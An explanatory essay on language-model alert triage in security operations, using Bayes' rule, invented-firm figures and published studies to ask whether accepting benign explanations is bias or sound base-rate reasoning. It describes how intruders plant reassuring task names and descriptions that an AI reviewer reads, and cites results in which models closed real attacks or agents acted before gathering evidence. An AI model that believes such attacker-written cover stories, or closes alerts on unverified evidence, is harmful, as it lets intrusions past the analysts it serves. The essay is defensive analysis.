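# Accepting Benign Explanations in Model-Driven Alert Triage: Bias or Correct Base-Rate Reasoning?

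## What a triage model decides, and what would make its lean a bias

Security teams run software that watches their computers and networks and raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Triage is the first decision on each alert, which is whether to close it as harmless and end the review or escalate it to a human analyst. Researchers and vendors now give this decision to language models, largely because there are too many alerts for people to read. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

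Many of these alerts concern system administration, which is usually innocent but which intruders also imitate. Almost any such alert can be given a benign explanation, one in which the activity is legitimate. A model that usually accepts this explanation may be reasoning correctly from the rarity of intrusions or accepting it too readily, and a tally of its verdicts looks much the same in either case.

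### From detection rule to verdict

Suppose an administrator's account creates a scheduled task (an instruction to run a program at a set time or when a set event occurs) on a server elsewhere in the network. Windows includes a command-line tool for this, schtasks.exe, whose /s flag names the remote machine. *CAR-2013-08-001*, a detection recipe from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, notes that adversaries use the tool and that administrators, scripts and software configurations also use it legitimately.

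On the server, the Windows task service receives a network connection and records in the system's settings database which program the new task will run. The software company Elastic publishes a rule for this sequence called *Remote Scheduled Task Creation*. The rule runs every five minutes, looks for an incoming connection followed within one minute by the settings change, and raises a medium-severity alert when it finds them. These two events don't show whether an administrator or someone else with an administrator's password created the task.

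That distinction has to come from context. Elastic's guide tells the reviewer to decode the task's action, check whether planned patches, installations or administrative work account for it, and read the logs of both machines from around the same time. According to *The Detection Gap*, a walkthrough by the security vendor Symantec, a legitimate task tends to have a change ticket, a signed program in an expected folder, an account with limited rights and a nightly or weekly schedule. A malicious one tends to have no change record, a program in a temporary folder or user profile, full system privileges, and a trigger that fires at every logon or restart. Plenty of legitimate tasks that were carelessly set up also have one or two of these malicious signs.

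A language model can gather this context through database queries. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes a workflow in which one call to the model chooses the queries, another summarises the results, and a last one gives a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. A verdict of further investigation repeats the loop, which runs at most twice. In a working queue, an alert is ultimately either closed or escalated, since one that stays uncertain still needs a person. An analyst who opens a needless escalation will discover the mistake, but a closed alert, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may receive no further review.

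### Why an innocent reading is always available

Intruders who use tools already installed for legitimate administration are said to be living off the land (LOTL). CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA and the FBI in warning that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using built-in administration tools to blend in with routine Windows activity. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), attackers use such tools because they are already present and trusted, attackers don't have to write their own, and defenders have few known-bad files or addresses to search for. The agency's own red teams (testers who attack an organisation with its permission) frequently work this way, and network defenders rarely detect them.

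The remote scheduled task is a standard example. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) records that APT29, the espionage group behind the SolarWinds compromise, created tasks on remote hosts to move through its victims' networks. The group also altered a legitimate task to run its own tools, then restored the original settings. Another group, APT41, created a task from a compromised account, a case that very closely resembles the example alert.

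Masquerading means making malicious files, tasks or accounts look legitimate. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020) lists dozens of task and service names that intruders chose for this purpose. One campaign used "WinUpdate", and the Qilin ransomware used "TVInstallRestore" to imitate the remote-support program TeamViewer. APT29 named one of its SolarWinds tasks "EventCacheManager" and gave it a path that looks like part of Windows. Intruders can also put a reassuring sentence in a task's description field.

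Living off the land and masquerading both leave the reviewer with an innocent reading. An intruder who lives off the land needs no cover story, because the logged act is the same one an administrator performs. In masquerading, the attacker writes a cover story and places it in fields that the reviewer will read. A single alert can contain both, as when an intruder uses schtasks.exe to create a task named after an update.

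### Innocence is likely, and attackers rely on that

Elastic's guide warns of a "high possibility of benign activity" behind remote task creation, because so much ordinary work depends on it. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign triggers" for alerts where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. If nearly all alerts of a kind are benign triggers, a reviewer who treats each one as a probable attack is wrong nearly every time. These errors reduce security as well as wasting paid time. Overloaded analysts investigate only some of the alerts they receive, and Eilertsen and colleagues link that overload to real incidents going unnoticed. CISA also criticises organisations that let service accounts and vulnerability scanners flood their analysts with records of routine work. On this view, a reviewer who has no specific reason to doubt an explanation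 that is true 9,999 times in 10,000, but doubts it anyway, neglects the base rate (the share of cases in a stated class that are malicious) and makes the team worse at finding intruders.

Opponents accept the numbers but deny that they settle the question. CISA calls it a common misconception that a legitimate administrative tool is safe to allow everywhere. Its red teams keep finding overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a tool that runs programs on other machines, which organisations made because their administrators use it regularly. Intruders then use these exceptions to move from machine to machine. *The Detection Gap* makes the same point about scheduled tasks, which are an effective attack technique precisely because legitimate use is so common. Base rates describe past alerts, but an attacker can choose the kind of activity that defenders are most likely to excuse (adversarial selection),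 and gains more by doing so the more reliably a team accepts innocent explanations. The count of past cases is also suspect, because any attack that someone wrongly closed was recorded as harmless.

Vendors don't even agree on how often these alerts are benign. Splunk's rule *Schtasks scheduling job on remote system* covers nearly the same behaviour as Elastic's. Splunk describes false positives from administrative work as "usually limited" and recommends investigating them anyway. The disagreement may come partly from what the rules catch. Elastic's matches remote task creation by any tool, including automated deployment software, while Splunk's looks for schtasks.exe command lines. (Splunk's published pattern also matches /sc, the flag that sets a task's schedule, so it would seem to catch many purely local tasks.) Neither vendor gives a count to support its description. A base rate is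 meaningful only for a reference class, a defined set of cases that someone has counted, and "remote scheduled tasks" isn't yet one.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. One concerns how often such activity is malicious at present, while the other concerns whether that frequency will hold once attackers adapt to it, and how far to trust evidence that an attacker can write. We can accept both if the calculation accounts for each separately.

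### Bayes' rule and an invented firm

Bayes' rule supplies the places. In its odds form, with two hypotheses, it reads:

P(malicious | evidence) / P(benign | evidence) = [P(malicious) / P(benign)] × [P(evidence | malicious) / P(evidence | benign)]

The left side is the odds of malice after the reviewer weighs the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, calculated from the prior, which is the probability of malice assigned before looking at the case. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often this evidence appears when the activity is malicious than when it is benign. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates the prior with medical diagnosis, where a doctor should consider how common a disorder is in the most relevant sub-population the patient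 belongs to. It also says that priors are often vague or indeterminate, which is true in security too.

The worked examples from here on use an invented firm and invented figures, which serve only to make the arithmetic concrete.

| Invented firm: class of alert | Alerts a year | Malicious | Base rate | Prior odds of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class: tasks created by the software-deployment account | 300,000 | 30 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 |
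| Rare class: tasks created by other accounts | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |

At this invented firm an escalation costs $100 of analyst time, and catching an attack at this alert avoids $200,000 of expected loss.

Suppose that the new task runs a program from a temporary folder, and that this feature is 20 times as common among the invented firm's malicious tasks as among its benign ones. In the common class, the odds of malice rise from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. In the rare class, they rise from 1:39 to 20:39, or about 34%. The same evidence leaves the first alert almost certainly benign but makes the second seriously suspicious. A model cannot assess both alerts correctly unless its input includes which account created the task.

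An accurate reviewer would judge both alerts probably benign, but whether to close them also depends on costs. The closing threshold is the probability of malice below which closing an alert costs less than escalating it. For the invented firm, this is roughly 0.05% ($100 divided by $200,000). Both alerts are above the threshold, so both should go to an analyst, including the one whose benign explanation is 99.8% likely to be true.

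### Three places for a bias

A "benign" verdict therefore depends on the model's prior, the weight it gives the evidence, and its threshold for closing an alert. Bias here means that at least one of these differs from its right value. The right prior is the base rate in the appropriate reference class, corrected for what the records miss and for what attackers are likely to do next. The right weight is the true likelihood ratio, and the right threshold depends on how much harm comes from closing a real attack and from escalating a benign alert. An error in any of the three can favour either a benign or a malicious verdict.

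A prior can be biased even when the count behind it is accurate, if that count carelessly pools classes of alert with different base rates. The invented firm's two classes together contain 40 malicious alerts out of 300,400, a base rate of about 0.013%. That is close enough for the deployment account, but nearly 190 times too low for the other accounts, where 10 of the 400 alerts are attacks. A model that relied on the pooled rate, with no further evidence, would close all 400 alerts and miss all ten attacks.

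A model weighs evidence wrongly when, for example, it treats the name "WinUpdate" as strong evidence that an alert is benign, although an intruder can use that name as easily as anyone else. It makes the opposite mistake when it treats the mere use of schtasks.exe as incriminating, although administrators use it constantly.

A biased threshold is perhaps the easiest of the three to introduce by accident. A model asked whether an alert is malicious or benign tends to give the more probable answer, so it closes any alert with less than a 50% chance of being malicious. That threshold is a thousand times too high for the invented firm. Even with a correct prior and correct weights, the model would close the alert with a 34% chance of being malicious.

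The threshold can sit outside the model. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), the model returns a verdict with a confidence, and a separate rule closes the alert only if the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. A stricter variant requires 0.9 and adds a limit on the risk score that earlier stages computed. Switching rules changes how often the system closes alerts without changing the model's assessment of them. A model's lean, its tendency towards one verdict, is therefore distinct from its ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Even if the confidence were well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities matched observed frequencies, a "benign" verdict at 0.9 would leave a 10% chance of malice, 200 times the invented firm's threshold.

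Designers sometimes stipulate the threshold. *REFINE* (2026), a framework for enterprise alert triage, aims to maximise accuracy on the condition that the system misses no threats. That condition is reasonable as a standard for passing a test, but as a rule for acting under uncertainty it sets the threshold at zero, so any alert with any chance of being malicious goes to an analyst. Given the invented firm's costs, this would be a bias towards suspicion.

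So neither a wrong verdict nor a long run of "benign" verdicts establishes a bias. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of automated incident investigation, says that a needless escalation typically reflects caution, while a dismissed attack more likely reflects hallucination or superficial reasoning. That may well be true of the agents it tests, but the error alone can't show it. In the invented firm's common class, a reviewer who had every quantity right, but no evidence beyond the class itself, would close all 300,000 alerts, including 30 attacks. Missing those attacks would be a real loss and a good reason to look for better evidence, but it would not make the reviewer biased.

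The same caution applies to measured results. Canale's model removed 90% of false positives but also 31–44% of attacks, and all five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared closed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, leaned the other way, treating harmless alerts as threats. Such figures give a miss rate (the share of malicious alerts that a system closes) or a lean, without identifying its cause. A 40% miss rate is alarming under almost any weighting of missed attacks against false alarms, but it could come from too low a prior probability of attack, too much weight on reassuring evidence, or a threshold that nobody chose deliberately, and each needs a different fix.

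## How often suspicious administrative activity turns out to be harmless

The argument for accepting a benign explanation is that few of the alerts a team receives come from intrusions. Security researchers have relied on this argument for over 25 years, although it originally applied to the software that raises alarms, not the people who review them.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Twenty of the million records are therefore intrusive, which is a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

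Now suppose that a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events. On an average day it raises two true alarms and one false one, so a third of its alarms are false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds that an alarm is real = (1 / 49,999) × (1 / 0.00001) ≈ 2 to 1

If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls from about 66% to 58%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the installation gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so about 2% of alarms are real.

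Axelsson assumed these inputs and called them subjective. He also compared published detector tests with the false-alarm rate he required, and several detectors produced false alarms at ten to a thousand times that rate. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still treats this constraint as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

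Whether the calculation supports presuming an alarm harmless depends on how rare intrusions are compared with false alarms, not on their rarity alone. Intrusions are equally rare in every version of the calculation, but a reviewer who dismissed all alarms would be right 98% of the time with the poor detector and only a third of the time with the excellent one. Rules for administrative activity resemble the poor detector by design, since a rule like Elastic's fires on remote task creation no matter who is responsible. Axelsson also saw habitual dismissal as a danger, and expected a low share of real alarms to teach the person on duty to "(un)safely ignore all alarms".

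### Network alerts at a research centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public count. It covers the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person security team watches a network partly open to outside researchers. The centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts over 578 days between December 2020 and July 2022, or about 25,000 a day.

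Only 1,114 of these alerts (0.01%) belonged to attacks that succeeded. Another 27% came from failed attacks, nearly all of them network scans, which the centre had blocked automatically. Benign triggers made up 49%, and the researchers could not confidently explain the remaining 24%. Practitioners surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) likewise attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

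The labels in this study are unusually good. Yang and colleagues identified the successful attacks from forensic reports instead of closed tickets, and two of the centre's analysts helped them write the rules for recognising benign triggers. Those rules were deliberately conservative, so 49% is a lower bound.

The 0.01% is much less reliable. All 1,114 alerts come from three attacks, and a single database compromise produced 1,101 of them, mostly because the intruder used the captured server to attempt over a thousand logins elsewhere. Without that attack, the share would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million, or about 1 in 1.1 million. The true share could also be higher than 0.01%, since the unexplained alerts may include attacks that the team missed. If 1 in 1,000 of them belonged to a real attack, the malicious share would be about four times as high.

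The study's results also apply poorly to administrative activity. Its largest groups of benign triggers were penetration tests by outside firms, logging failures, and outside domain names hosted on internal addresses. Scheduled tasks leave much of their evidence on the machines that run them, and Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to alerts based on machine-level evidence. Four of the 11 successful attacks at the centre between 2018 and 2022 triggered no relevant network alert, and the intruder was using a compromised account in all four. The count is therefore least informative about intruders who look like legitimate users.

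### Incidents that Microsoft's customers graded

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) reports how analysts at Microsoft's customers graded incidents, which are groups of related alerts. Across 12 regions, the analysts graded 19% of incidents as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as "benign positives". The share of true positives ranged from 13% to 29% between regions. It was 14% in the region that supplied GUIDE, Microsoft's public dataset of about a million graded incidents.

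These percentages describe the sample on which Microsoft trained a triage model, not all the incidents its customers saw. Microsoft dropped ungraded incidents and kept at most 1,000 examples for each combination of detection rules and grade. If a rule had produced 50,000 harmless incidents and 200 malicious ones, the sample would keep 1,000 and 200, raising the malicious share from 0.4% to 17%. The cap probably makes attacks look more common than they are, though how much depends on how repetitive the harmless incidents were.

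Analysts also grade only some incidents. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the measured share of incidents that are harmless. Analysts might leave obviously harmless incidents ungraded, or they might close those in bulk and leave the difficult ones.

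The grades don't have fixed meanings either. Freitas and Gharib treat a benign positive as an informational incident, while *SecEncoder* (2024) uses the term for benign behaviour such as red-team exercises. Freitas and Gharib blame the lack of a standard definition for most of their model's errors, 81% of which involved confusing benign positives with another grade.

If the 19% figure is right, an incident is still about four times as likely to be harmless as not. Those odds alone don't justify closing it, because 19% is 380 times the invented firm's closing threshold of 0.05%. A low base rate can also make errors look smaller than they are. Freitas and Gharib say their model rarely dismisses real attacks, citing a rate of 2.4%, but that is a share of all the incidents in the test. The model dismissed 220 of the 1,149 real attacks, or 19%.

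### Harmless alerts from coding agents

Coding agents, language models that run commands on a developer's machine, have begun to trigger alerts that used to suggest an intruder. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) describes a week of data from Sophos, a security vendor. Agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex decrypted browser credentials, listed the contents of the Windows credential store, wrote to the startup folder and downloaded files with built-in system tools, which is a common way of living off the land.

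Another vendor, Intezer, sells automated triage. Its article *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) classifies 94.1% of alerts caused by AI tools and agents as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% as real attacks. The version in The Hacker News (2026) reports that about 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts were AI-related, so 0.02% is only about 15 alerts. The volume grew by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026.

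Intezer sorted these alerts itself and has a commercial interest in showing that there are too many for people to handle, so the percentages need independent confirmation. They also depend on counting only confirmed compromises as attacks. An agent running with its permission safeguards disabled counts as a risk rather than an attack, although many firms would want an analyst to see it.

Growth in harmless activity lowers a base rate even when there are just as many attacks. Suppose that coding agents at the invented firm start creating 600 harmless scheduled tasks a year under developers' accounts. The rare class grows from 400 alerts to 1,000, still with ten attacks, and its base rate falls from 2.5% to 1%. Nothing has become safer about the original 400 alerts. A reviewer who can see which tasks came from an agent should put them in a class of their own and keep using 2.5% for the rest,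 while one who can't must make do with 1%. (An intruder might also take over an agent, so the new class wouldn't have a base rate of exactly zero for long.)

### The same activity can have several base rates

In Axelsson's installation, the base rate of intrusions is 1 in 50,000 among events and, with his best detector, 2 in 3 among alarms. A reviewer looking at an alarm needs the rate for alarms. Using the event rate ignores that the detector fired, and leads the reviewer to dismiss alarms that are mostly real. Starting from the alarm rate and then treating the alarm as additional evidence is also a mistake, because it counts the alarm twice. A language model told only that "intrusions are rare" could easily make either mistake, since the statement could refer to events or to alarms.

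Each stage of filtering changes the rate again. *ADR* (2026) describes a company's system for monitoring its AI agents, in which two automated tiers choose the sessions that people review. Of those sessions, 34% were true positives, 17% were real but authorised activity such as penetration testing, and 49% were false positives. This is compatible with Intezer's one attack in 5,000 alerts, because the automated tiers had already removed sessions that looked ordinary, and the most common true positives were exposed credentials, which Intezer might well have classed as risks rather than attacks.

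Test sets also have base rates, which their designers choose. Harmless cases make up 40.2% of *SIR-Bench*, a mix that supposedly approximates production. Liu and Wang (2026) test *HESP*, a system that directs small language models through an investigation, in an environment where four of the eight possible causes of an alert are malicious. A model that has learned either mix would badly overestimate the chance of an attack at the research centre in Illinois.

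| Source | What each case is | What counts as malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Network alert at one research centre | Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same alerts | Successful or failed attack | 27.4% |
| Intezer | Alert caused by an AI tool or agent | Confirmed compromise | 0.02% |
| Intezer | Same alerts | Compromise or genuine risk | 5.8% |
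| Freitas and Gharib | Graded incident in a capped sample | Analyst's grade of "true positive" | 19% |
| *ADR* | AI-agent session sent to a human reviewer | Analyst's label of "true positive", often exposed credentials | 34% |
| *SIR-Bench* | Test case | Attack case | 59.8% |

Changing the definition of malice multiplies Yang and colleagues' figure by more than 2,000 for the same alerts. Neither definition is wrong, since a team deciding whether to begin a forensic investigation cares about successful attacks, while a team deciding which addresses to block also cares about failed ones. For triage, the definition should cover any alert the team would regret closing.

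Rule tuning affects the rate too. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds reported volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, with no standard benchmark. Two firms with the same number of attacks could easily have base rates that differ tenfold because one has noisier rules. Rules also change over time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triaging individual alerts from permanently narrowing the rules that produce false positives. Narrowing a rule raises the malicious share of the remaining alerts, but an attack that fits the new exclusion will never be counted.

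### The missing count for administrative tools

Nobody appears to have published a base rate for built-in administrative tools. The Illinois data comes from network monitoring, and the Microsoft paper breaks its grades down by region, not by technique. The rate could vary widely across endpoint alerts (those raised on individual computers), given that about 61% of detections were malicious in one sample that researchers used to test language models.

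GUIDE might allow a partial count, because it records the MITRE techniques associated with each alert and the grade of the incident that contains it. A researcher could select the incidents that involve scheduled tasks and calculate how many were true positives. This would be more informative than Elastic's and Splunk's verbal descriptions. But the grade applies to the whole incident, so a routine scheduled task would count as malicious if it happened to be part of an incident that began with a phishing email. The result would also mix organisations that administer their machines in very different ways.

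A figure like 9,999 harmless cases in 10,000 is plausible for a busy deployment account, but no public data shows that it holds for these tools in general. A firm that wants such a figure has to count how many of its own alerts turned out to be harmless.

### How a missed attack becomes a benign record

Firms normally use their tickets to count how often suspicious administrative activity is harmless, but an attack wrongly closed as benign is counted as harmless too. Each such mistake lowers the recorded rate of attacks, which makes the next similar mistake look more reasonable.

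The invented firm's rare class has 400 alerts and ten attacks a year. Suppose that reviewers escalate six of the attacks and close the other four. The tickets then show an attack rate of 1.5%, although the true rate is 2.5%. The next year, a triage model that uses the recorded rate closes alerts a little more readily and catches only four of another ten attacks, so the recorded rate falls to 1%. The number of attacks hasn't changed, but anyone reading the records would conclude that this kind of activity was becoming safer.

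The same tickets distort any test of the model. Measured against the first year's records, the original reviewers have a miss rate of zero, because they escalated every attack that the records contain. A better model that escalated all ten attacks would appear to have raised four false alarms. The correction is simple in principle:

true base rate = recorded base rate / (1 − miss rate)

Here that is 1.5% / 0.6 = 2.5%. But the miss rate has to come from outside the tickets, for example from audits of closed alerts. Needless escalations don't offset the error, because analysts usually correct them.

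Mislabelled closures do most harm in a class whose recorded attack rate is just under the closing threshold. If the invented firm's tickets show 30 attacks among the 300,000 alerts in its common class, the true number would have to reach 150 before the base rate equalled the 0.05% threshold. Reviewers would have to be missing 80% of attacks for it to be wrong to close these alerts when there is no other evidence. In the rare class, the recorded rate is far above the threshold whether it is 1% or 2.5%.

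There is some evidence that closed records conceal real infections. The Hacker News, in an article on Intezer's 2026 report, describes live memory scans that followed 82,000 endpoint alerts. The scans found 2,600 active infections, 51% of which the firms' existing security products had already marked as mitigated. These errors differ slightly from false "benign" verdicts, because the products had detected a threat and wrongly recorded that it was gone. The 3.2% infection rate may also be too high for ordinary alerts if Intezer scanned the more suspicious ones. The article also calculates that an average organisation misses 54 threats a year by taking "one percent" of 450,000 alerts, but one percent would be 4,500, and the article had introduced the percentage as a share of confirmed incidents.

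Researchers' own datasets can have the same weakness. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examined a small collection of computer-memory snapshots, 15 of them labeled benign. All 15 had some recorded feature that could indicate an intrusion, such as signs of code injection, and detection rules rated at least 11 of them as high or critical severity. The snapshots therefore couldn't be used as a verified sample of harmless activity, although the rules may have been oversensitive and these findings don't show that the machines were infected.

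### Believing people when lies are rare

Timothy Levine, who studies lying, makes a similar argument for trust. According to his 2014 truth-default theory, people normally assume others are honest without considering the alternative. They become suspicious when prompted by something such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this default serves people well, because most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies.

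Hee Sun Park and Levine had published the arithmetic in 2001:

accuracy = (share of messages that are honest × share of honest messages believed) + (share that are lies × share of lies disbelieved)

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people correctly judged about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. When half the messages are lies, as in a typical experiment, they are right about 54% of the time. If only 1% were lies, the same people would be right about 61% of the time, and someone who believed everything would be right 99% of the time.

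The formula applies directly to triage. Suppose a reviewer at the invented firm recognises 90% of attacks and correctly clears 95% of harmless alerts. In the common class, this reviewer is right 95% of the time, while one who closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time. Even in the rare class, closing every alert is right 97.5% of the time, compared with about 94.9% for the skilled reviewer, although it misses all ten attacks. In the Park-Levine model, trust is accurate when deceit is rare, but accuracy gives a missed intrusion and a needless escalation equal weight.

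The parallel is weaker in other respects. Truth-default theory describes how people behave before anything has made them suspicious, whereas an alert exists because some activity has already matched a rule for suspicious behavior. The theory therefore implies that a reviewer should examine the evidence instead of falling back on trust. A rule that fires on every remote scheduled task seems to give a reviewer barely any reason for suspicion, but that wouldn't excuse the same trust when an alert comes from a rule that rarely fires on legitimate work.

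An intruder who is living off the land makes no statement for the reviewer to believe, so the innocent explanation is the reviewer's own guess. Masquerading is closer to lying, and so is sending a false reply from a compromised account when an analyst asks about a task.

The largest difference is that a reviewer who wrongly closes an alert may never find out, and will go on trusting the same kind of activity, with a ticket that appears to support the decision. People often discover a lie days or weeks later, through a confession or outside evidence, and can then trust the liar less.

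## How much an innocent explanation should count as evidence

A reviewer who knows the base rate may then be told that a new scheduled task installs an update. How far this explanation should lower the probability of malice depends on its likelihood ratio.

An innocent explanation is evidence against malice only if it is more common among benign cases than among malicious ones. An explanation that fits the facts well is common among benign cases, but if an attacker could supply it as easily as an administrator, it is about as common among malicious ones. The ratio of the two frequencies is then close to 1, and the explanation barely changes the probability of malice.

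### A plausible story and a confirmed record

In the invented firm's rare class, ten of the 400 alerts a year are attacks. Suppose that 95% of the benign tasks come with a plausible story, such as a sensible name and a description that mentions maintenance. Most intruders take the same trouble, so 90% of the malicious tasks have one too. Suppose also that reviewers can find an approved change record for 95% of the benign tasks, but for only 1% of the malicious ones. Then:

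odds of malice, given a plausible story = (1 / 39) × (0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 1 to 41

odds of malice, given a confirmed record = (1 / 39) × (0.01 / 0.95) ≈ 1 to 3,705

| Invented firm, rare class (prior 2.5%) | Share of benign tasks | Share of malicious tasks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 2.4% |
| No plausible story | 5% | 10% | 2 | 4.9% |
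| Confirmed change record | 95% | 1% | 0.011 | 0.03% |
| No confirmed change record | 5% | 99% | 19.8 | 34% |

The story and the record are equally common among benign tasks, so anyone who checked only whether the explanation fits would consider them equally good evidence. If the invented firm closed every alert that had a plausible story, it would dismiss nine of its ten attacks. If it closed only alerts with a confirmed record, its analysts would review about 29 alerts a year, roughly ten of them attacks, and it would miss one attack in ten years.

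The 0.03% is below the firm's closing threshold of 0.05%, but not by much. To bring this class under the threshold, an explanation has to be about 51 times as common among benign tasks as among malicious ones. If 2% of the malicious tasks matched a change record, instead of 1%, the probability would be 0.054% and the alert should go to an analyst. A firm with ten attacks a year can't distinguish 1% from 2% by counting, so it has to reason about how hard the record would be to forge or borrow.

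The same record can also be enough evidence for one alert but not for another. At the invented firm, a rare-class task that runs from a temporary folder has a 34% chance of being malicious. If the folder and the record are independent pieces of evidence, a confirmed record lowers that chance to about 0.5%, which is still ten times the threshold.

### What makes an account confirmed

A ticket number in a task's description field offers only a plausible explanation until someone opens the ticket, because an intruder can write the description. Canale found that a model closed more alerts about real attacks when innocent explanations appeared in fields that attackers control. Confirmation has to come from a source that the task's creator could not easily have written to.

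The record also has to cover the task in question. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to language-model agents that take consequential actions, such as issuing refunds or changing infrastructure. In its test, an agent that reads the amount of one charge has not established the amount of another, even if the two amounts are identical. Likewise, a record approving last week's patching on one server doesn't account for a task on a different server today.

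Knowing that an action needs evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will collect it. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, made the right judgement in 97.7% of Lin and colleagues' static cases, where it only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action. When it had to gather the evidence itself before taking a single action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. The ten configurations they tested ranged from 31.3% to 61.1% on this task, and many failures occurred because the agent acted before establishing the required facts. None of the tasks was alert triage, but closing an alert because a change record probably exists would be the same kind of failure.

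A benign explanation that the model comes up with itself, as it must when an intruder lives off the land, is weaker evidence than a planted one. A capable language model can attribute almost any scheduled task to routine maintenance, whoever created it, so its success in doing so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Some innocent-looking details should raise suspicion. If a genuine updater always installs its program in one folder, a task with the updater's name that runs a program from another folder is more likely to come from an intruder than from the updater. The cover story then has a ratio above 1, but only a reviewer who knows the correct folder will notice.

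### Judging the evidence separately from the conclusion

Intelligence analysts have faced the same problem with troop movements and diplomatic assurances. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA-sponsored research in which a computer stored the current odds between two hypotheses, such as imminent war and no imminent war. When new evidence arrived, analysts judged how likely it would be if each hypothesis were true. The computer, rather than the analysts, then updated the odds.

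For triage, this means asking how often an administrator's task would have this description and how often an intruder's would, instead of asking whether it looks benign. Reviewers tend to skip the question about the intruder. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which sets out another CIA technique, goes further and tells analysts to delete evidence with no diagnostic value. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the technique's purpose as countering confirmation bias, partly by making analysts rate each item against every hypothesis. An analyst who followed it would probably delete the invented firm's plausible stories.

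Whether language models can supply usable numbers is less clear. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment that asked how likely a pilot, and then a flight attendant, was to be in contact with air traffic control. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always put the flight attendant's likelihood at zero, which makes the ratio between the two infinite. Only about a quarter of human participants did this, and the rest gave median ratios of 4 for female targets and 9 for male ones. Both models are old, but the error would be serious in triage. If a model put the likelihood of an intruder's task matching a change record at zero, any match would reduce the probability of malice to zero, and no other evidence could raise it.

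### Counting the base rate twice

Many benign explanations just restate the base rate. "Remote scheduled tasks are usually routine administration" may be true, but the prior already includes it. A reviewer who starts with a low prior and then lowers it again for this reason counts the same fact twice.

Suppose a reviewer at the invented firm starts with prior odds of 1 to 39 for the rare class, then treats "these are usually harmless" as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/39. The odds fall to 1 to 1,521, or a probability of about 0.07%, although the reviewer has learned nothing about this particular task. A mildly reassuring detail with a ratio of 1/2 would then lower the probability to 0.03%, and the reviewer would close the alert. The correct probability is 1.3%, about 25 times the threshold.

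A language model could easily make this mistake if its instructions stated the base rate, since it will also have learned from its training data that administrators create most scheduled tasks, and the two overlap. Information that puts an alert in a narrower reference class does add something new, but the prior for that class should replace the old one rather than multiply it. If the reviewer discovers that the deployment account created the task, the prior at the invented firm changes from 2.5% to 0.01%.

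Zlotnick describes a subtler version. Analysts have to judge both whether a report is accurate and what it would mean if it were, and their existing opinion influences the first judgement. In 1962 some of them doubted refugees who said they had seen missiles in Cuba, perhaps because they already doubted that the Soviet Union would send any. If so, they counted their low prior twice, first when they gave the reports less weight and again when they calculated the odds. A reviewer who distrusts a suspicious log entry because "it's always a misconfiguration" does the same thing.

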